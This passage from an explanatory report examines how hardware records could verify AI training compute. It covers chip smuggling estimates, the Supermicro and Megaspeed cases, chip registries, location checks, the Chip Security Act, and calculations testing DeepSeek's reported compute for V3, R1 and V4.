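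Epoch estimates smuggling from the resale side by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. Epoch assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000, below its final estimate of 169,000 for that year.

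Epoch averages the two sides, giving more weight to diversion. This narrows the range, which is justified only to the extent that the two sides' errors are independent. They are not fully independent, because both sides use some of the same cases and depend on what journalists found.

Earlier estimates are similar but not independent either. In a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) also describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock sellers reported implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the study's estimate through 2025 and got 452,000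 H100-equivalents. Epoch's resale model also borrows heavily from it.

Customs data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and these figures cover only one route. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but can't confirm Epoch's total.

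C4ADS (2026), a report from a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, also found diverted chips in public records. The group considers its count almost certainly too low because it covers only six months of government records and includes only chips that the documents named explicitly.

A smuggled chip can distort two upper bounds. It may stay on the books of the Southeast Asian company that bought it, which makes that company's bound too high, while the bound for its real user in China is too low. A checker can't correct the second error with Epoch's national estimate, because Epoch doesn't identify who uses the chips. Adding all 1.6 million H100-equivalents to one developer's list would be safe, but it would raise the 90-day bound by 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP at 8-bit precision, so almost any claim would pass.

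### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Supermicro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names them as co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025. They also allege that the defendants deceived inspectors about where the servers were.

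Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026) and still denied the charges after Sun's plea (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang has not appeared in court, and Sun's sentencing is due in September 2027 (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*).

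Supermicro is not a defendant. It says it is cooperating with the investigation and has cut ties with all three men. It also says an independent review found that its current senior managers didn't know about the alleged scheme.

Sun's plea makes it much harder to dismiss the allegations as a whole, but it doesn't establish how many of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China. The difference between $510 million and $2.5 billion equals about 112,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio Epoch uses for this case.

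### The gap in Megaspeed's fleet

Epoch quotes a news investigation that found Megaspeed had imported hardware containing at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued servers equivalent to only about 86,000 GPUs at the company's sites. The difference is about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports.

Such a gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show where the chips went. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch estimates the missing GPUs at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, assuming 80% were B200s, so its figure depends on the types of chip as well as the count.

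The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) reports that the US Departments of Commerce and Justice confirmed on 16 November 2026 that they were criminally investigating Megaspeed. Commerce had begun looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The following month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list and US agents inspected the company in person. In their statement, the departments announced no charges against Megaspeed, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says its business is lawful, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*.

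Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* relays a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the parent went on the "no sell" list. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department permitted the shipments. If the report is correct, anyone who searched shipping records only for the parent's name would have missed these chips.

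### What a chip registry would add

A registry like the international directory that Shavit proposes would identify each missing chip, instead of leaving only an estimate of how many are missing. Suppose a manufacturer has shipped 1,000,000 chips. Owners confirm that they have 970,000, dealers hold 15,000 and recyclers have certified the destruction of 10,000. The registry would give the serial number and last confirmed holder of each of the remaining 5,000. If 4,600 of them last belonged to the same company, investigators could start with that company.

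Registry entries still depend on what owners report. A company could confirm every year that it had 20,000 chips after selling half of them, so inspectors would need to examine a random sample in person. If neither the seller nor the buyer reported a sale, the registry would show the old owner until somebody checked.

A registry would have to cover every important manufacturer. A US registry could require entries from Nvidia and AMD, but probably not from Huawei in China. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former US congressman. Epoch attributes all of Huawei's chips to China as a whole because it hasn't estimated how many each company has.

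Informants could reveal sites that appear in no records. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, passed the US Senate in May 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) but still needed House approval.

### How a location check works

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known location sends it the kind of challenge that inspectors can use to verify a chip's cryptographic identity, and measures how long the signed reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the distance is at most

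d = c × t / 2

where c is 300,000 kilometres per second and t is the time for the round trip. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres. It can't be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. This also limits the trick of forwarding a challenge to a chip in another country, because the extra distance delays the reply.

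A slow reply is much less informative. Congested networks and busy computers can delay the reply from a chip in the next building, so the method can confirm that a chip is nearby but can't prove that it is far away. A chip that never replies may be in China, broken, or disconnected from the internet.

Location checks would help someone checking training compute less than they would help a customs officer. A chip 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur may be where its export licence allows and still be in a data centre that the developer never declared. A location check doesn't show which company controls the chip or what it is computing, and it doesn't cover chips that were never enrolled in the system.

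### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal for location checks is the bipartisan Chip Security Act. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals as the options. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the law might not lead to electronic location checks.

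Rehman, who mentions having no legal experience, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which a company might be able to predict. The requirement also covers only chips abroad, so it would not help check an American developer's domestic fleet.

By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Trump administration had discussed the act with lawmakers but not endorsed it. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing anonymous sources, that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the final package. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for the past half century, so the act was likely to become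 law.

### Cost, privacy and chips already sold

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, disagrees, saying Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to a request to confirm it. A signed reply to a timed message doesn't require unusual technology, so the harder questions are probably how well the system would resist tampering and who would run it.

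The former congressman writing in Townhall argues that the act and two related bills would raise costs for American sellers and encourage customers to buy elsewhere. He compares them with a 1998 law, which he voted for, that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. Because the three bills also include new licensing rules and limits on chipmaking equipment, the comparison is weaker evidence about the cost of location checks alone. Supporters expect American sales to increase instead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that officials could approve more exports if they could verify where the chips ended up.

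The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that building location checks into chips could create weaknesses for attackers to exploit. Customers may also worry that a foreign government could monitor their data centres. The Action Fund responds that location signals can protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. The timing method partly supports this, since it needs only an identifier and an approximate distance, not the customer's data. But a government that collected the replies for every chip would learn roughly how much computing capacity each country had, and a registry of owners would reveal the same about each company.

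None of these systems would easily cover the chips that companies have already sold. Manufacturers could enter old shipments in a registry, but they may know only the first buyer. Some recent chips might support location checks after a firmware update, but the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to install it. The bill's wording could cover an old chip when someone re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, but not one that stays where it is.

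New chips will soon outnumber these older ones, but the older ones could still be used to reach the legal thresholds for training compute, which are fixed numbers of operations. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation needs 32,500 H100s, less than 0.2% of the capacity that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025.

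## What could hardware records settle in the dispute over DeepSeek-V3?

In December 2024 the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek released its language model DeepSeek-V3 and put the cost of training it at about $5.6 million. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips. Both figures could be right, although some press coverage presented the second as a refutation of the first.

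### What DeepSeek claimed

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each token passes through only part of the network. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says the company trained it on 2,048 H800s, and breaks down the chip-hours:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
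| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

The $5.576 million figure is the number of hours multiplied by an assumed rental price. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, according to SemiAnalysis, so a checker shouldn't expect to find a payment of that amount in its accounts.

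The report states that these costs exclude earlier research and experiments. One of those experiments tested 8-bit arithmetic before DeepSeek used it for V3. DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about 1 trillion tokens each and compared the results with 16-bit versions. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a compute figure of 155 billion operations per token for a model like the larger one. Training it twice, once in each format, would take about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 8% of the compute for V3 itself.

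### Do the numbers fit together?

Dividing 2,788,000 hours by 2,048 chips gives 1,361 hours, or about 57 days. The architecture-based formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The formula needs the active parameters here. Using all 671 billion would make the answer 18 times too high.

The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the cluster could have performed 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP of 16-bit arithmetic in 57 days. The claim therefore implies utilisation of about 33%, or 35% if only the pre-training hours are counted. But V3's training used 8-bit arithmetic for most of the heavy calculation, and utilisation during pre-training was only 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak. All these figures are plausible for H800s.

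Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, give a slightly higher compute figure of 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The difference probably comes from attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, which the simple formula largely ignores. A separate study, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the number DeepSeek reported. Its predicted cost is only $2.9 million because it prices a GPU-hour at about $1.16 instead of $2.

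This agreement makes a careless error unlikely, but it doesn't verify the claim. Because DeepSeek released the trained model, outsiders can count its parameters, but not the tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens in the same number of hours, utilisation would have been 35% of the 8-bit peak, which would be impressive but possible.

The numerical precision also affects whether chip-hours can show that V3 was below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The correct upper bound for this model uses the 8-bit peak and is 2.0 × 10^25, so chip-hours alone can't show this, even though the estimate based on V3's architecture is only a third of the threshold. Using the 16-bit peak would give a bound of 9.9 × 10^24, just below the threshold, and would wrongly rule out a crossing.

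### What could 50,000 chips have done?

The rival figure comes from Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an article by the consultancy SemiAnalysis. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that it had ordered many more H20s. The H20 is a slower Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China after the United States restricted the H800 as well. The article doesn't give a number of H20s, but subtracting the H800s and H100s from the total leaves about 30,000. These figures are estimates, and the article includes no invoices or serial numbers that a checker could verify.

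The H20's commonly cited 16-bit peak is about 148 trillion FLOP/s, or 15% of the H100's, and its 8-bit peak is twice that. The mix of chips therefore matters a great deal for the upper bound over V3's 57 days:

| Hardware | 16-bit bound (FLOP) | 8-bit bound (FLOP) | 8-bit bound divided by V3's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's stated 2,048 H800s | 9.9 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 6 |
| 50,000 chips, all as fast as an H100 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 148 |
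| 20,000 H100s and H800s, plus 30,000 H20s | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 72 |
| 20,000 H100s and H800s only | 9.7 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 | 59 |

Treating all 50,000 as H100s roughly doubles the bound. Patel and colleagues themselves warned against that reading.

The last row may be closest to what DeepSeek had during the run. The estimate describes January 2025, and some of the H20s may still have been on order. V3's training data extended to July 2024, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so the run probably took place in the second half of that year. But without delivery records, a safe bound has to include the H20s.

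The hardware records also have to include older chips. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that set up DeepSeek in 2023, bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, which are not counted among the 50,000 Hoppers. At full 16-bit speed, these A100s could have performed another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 57 days, more than four times V3's estimated training compute.

### Why a large fleet and a small run are compatible

DeepSeek's figures describe one training run, while the SemiAnalysis estimate covers all the chips DeepSeek could use. The 2,048 chips DeepSeek reports for the run would be about 4% of that fleet, or a fifth of its H800s. Patel and colleagues describe the fleet as shared with High-Flyer, spread over several places, and used for trading, inference and research as well as training. Even without the H20s, the fleet's 20,000 chips provide 175 million chip-hours a year, and V3 would have used 1.6% of them. That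 is lower than the 3% to 5% estimated for GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, but unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek shares its chips with a hedge fund.

The difference in dollars has a similar explanation. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, or $32,000 per chip for 50,000 chips. At that price, the hardware for the V3 run would have cost about $66 million. If it lasts four years, 57 days of depreciation would come to $2.6 million, before electricity and other running costs. A company could therefore own $1.6 billion of servers and truthfully value the computing for one run at $5.6 million.

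If the fleet estimate is roughly right, it contradicts the broader claim, which other people drew from DeepSeek's figures, that the company developed its models with 2,048 chips and a total budget of $6 million. Tom's Hardware thought the estimate undermined the idea that DeepSeek had reinvented AI training with far less investment than its rivals. That is a reasonable conclusion about investment, but the size of the fleet doesn't show how many chips trained V3.

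Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek write that their network design could connect 16,384 GPUs but that "just over two thousand" were deployed because of policy and regulatory constraints. If that figure describes the network that trained V3, it fits both accounts. It is easy to misread as a count of every GPU the company had, which would conflict with the SemiAnalysis estimate.

The estimate also conflicts with Nvidia's account of which chips DeepSeek used. According to CTV News, Nvidia told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s, while US officials said it had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after export controls began. An invoice or serial number could help settle that disagreement, which matters for export law but makes almost no difference to the compute bound.

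DeepSeek's estimated fleet was large enough to train V3 with ten times the stated compute. But with 37 billion active parameters, such a run would have needed about 148 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as DeepSeek reports for its much larger 2026 model. V3's published design is therefore stronger evidence against such a large understatement than any list of chips.

### Which records would have tested each side?

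A checker would have needed different records for the run and the fleet:

| Record | Test of DeepSeek's run | Test of the SemiAnalysis estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs, matched to chip serial numbers | Shows how many chips worked on V3 and for how long | Little help |
| DeepSeek's and High-Flyer's asset registers | Shows whether they owned 2,048 H800s at the time | Tests the total, if nothing is missing |
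| Invoices and delivery records | Shows whether the H800s arrived before the run | Separates H20s delivered from H20s on order |
| Network diagrams and switch purchases | Shows how many chips could work closely together | Little help |
| Power readings by site | Shows whether the cluster was busy for 57 days | Gives a rough total, if every site is known |

The registers of both companies are necessary because they share hardware, and the checker would have to remove any duplicates.

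Network records would be unusually informative here. Figures from Zhao and colleagues imply that connecting 2,048 chips takes 96 switches of the type DeepSeek used, while their full design for 16,384 chips takes 768. An order for several hundred switches would give the checker a reason to ask what the switches connected, though it would not prove that the V3 run was larger than stated.

A physical count would have tested only the estimate of DeepSeek's total fleet, since the company could have trained V3 on 2,048 chips whether it had 50,000 or only those 2,048. The upper bound on compute would rule out 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 57 days only if DeepSeek had fewer than about 340 H800s.

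Of the records in the table, only job logs could directly show whether V3 took more computing than DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek produces these logs itself, so a checker would want to compare them with power readings or the chips' built-in counters from the same weeks.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model based on V3, in January 2025. Patel and colleagues noted that the original R1 paper omitted the compute used, and argued that DeepSeek left the figure out because it would reveal that the company had more accelerators than its public account suggested.

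DeepSeek supplied the number that September, in the supplement to a *Nature* paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. An updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same account:

| Work | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an earlier experimental model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
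| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

DeepSeek's figures for R1 are also consistent. DeepSeek reports using 512 H800s for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 hours on R1, or 101,000 and 41,000 chip-hours. The total is only 5% of V3's, so it doesn't support the suspicion that R1 needed a very large fleet. But these figures are DeepSeek's own and cover only the listed stages.

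Headlines about a $294,000 model repeated the mistake people had made with V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says this cost came on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. The European rules would likewise include the base model's compute in R1's total. That total is at most 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, if V3's pre-training took 3.7 × 10^24 and the chips ran at full 8-bit speed for all the remaining reported hours. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1 at about 4 × 10^24 and says many claims about how cheap it was are overstated.

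The supplement also disclosed that DeepSeek had used A100s for preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. CTV News describes this as the first time the company acknowledged owning any. The disclosure shows that DeepSeek had hardware other than H800s, but not how many A100s it had or whether it had any H100s.

### V4 and the alleged Blackwell chips

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, and V4-Flash, which has 13 billion, on 32 trillion. The simple formula of six FLOP per active parameter per token gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for Pro and 2.5 × 10^24 for Flash.

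V4-Pro's estimated training compute is about 3% below the European threshold, not counting post-training. For V3, the stages after pre-training added nearly 5% to the chip-hours, and a similar addition would put V4-Pro above the threshold. The estimate can't show which side V4-Pro is on, so hardware logs would be more useful for V4-Pro than they were for V3.

DeepSeek has disclosed less about the hardware for V4 than it did for V3. The V3 report has a section on its compute cluster, but the V4 report's table of contents lists none. DeepSeek does say in the V4 report that it tested one of its techniques for speeding up the model on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend accelerators. This shows that it could use both types, but not which one it used to train V4.

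If each chip did as much computation per hour as in V3's pre-training, pre-training V4-Pro would take about 7.9 million H800-hours. DeepSeek's old cluster of 2,048 chips would need 160 days, longer than most leading runs take. That suggests DeepSeek used a larger or newer cluster, although the run may have been slow or more efficient than V3's.

In December 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Blackwells, a newer Nvidia chip. The chips had allegedly passed an inspection in data centres abroad before someone dismantled the installations and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers", according to The Decoder.

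Two months later, a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). According to Deccan Herald, the official declined to say how the government knew. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. These allegations deserve investigation, but without the underlying evidence they don't establish which chips trained V4.

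If a Blackwell did the work of 2.5 H800s, only about 1,500 Blackwells, housed in fewer than 200 eight-chip servers, could pre-train V4-Pro in 90 days. If the alleged smuggling route was real, a single inspection abroad would have found every chip in place. Inspectors would have had to return and look for the same serial numbers to discover that the chips had moved.
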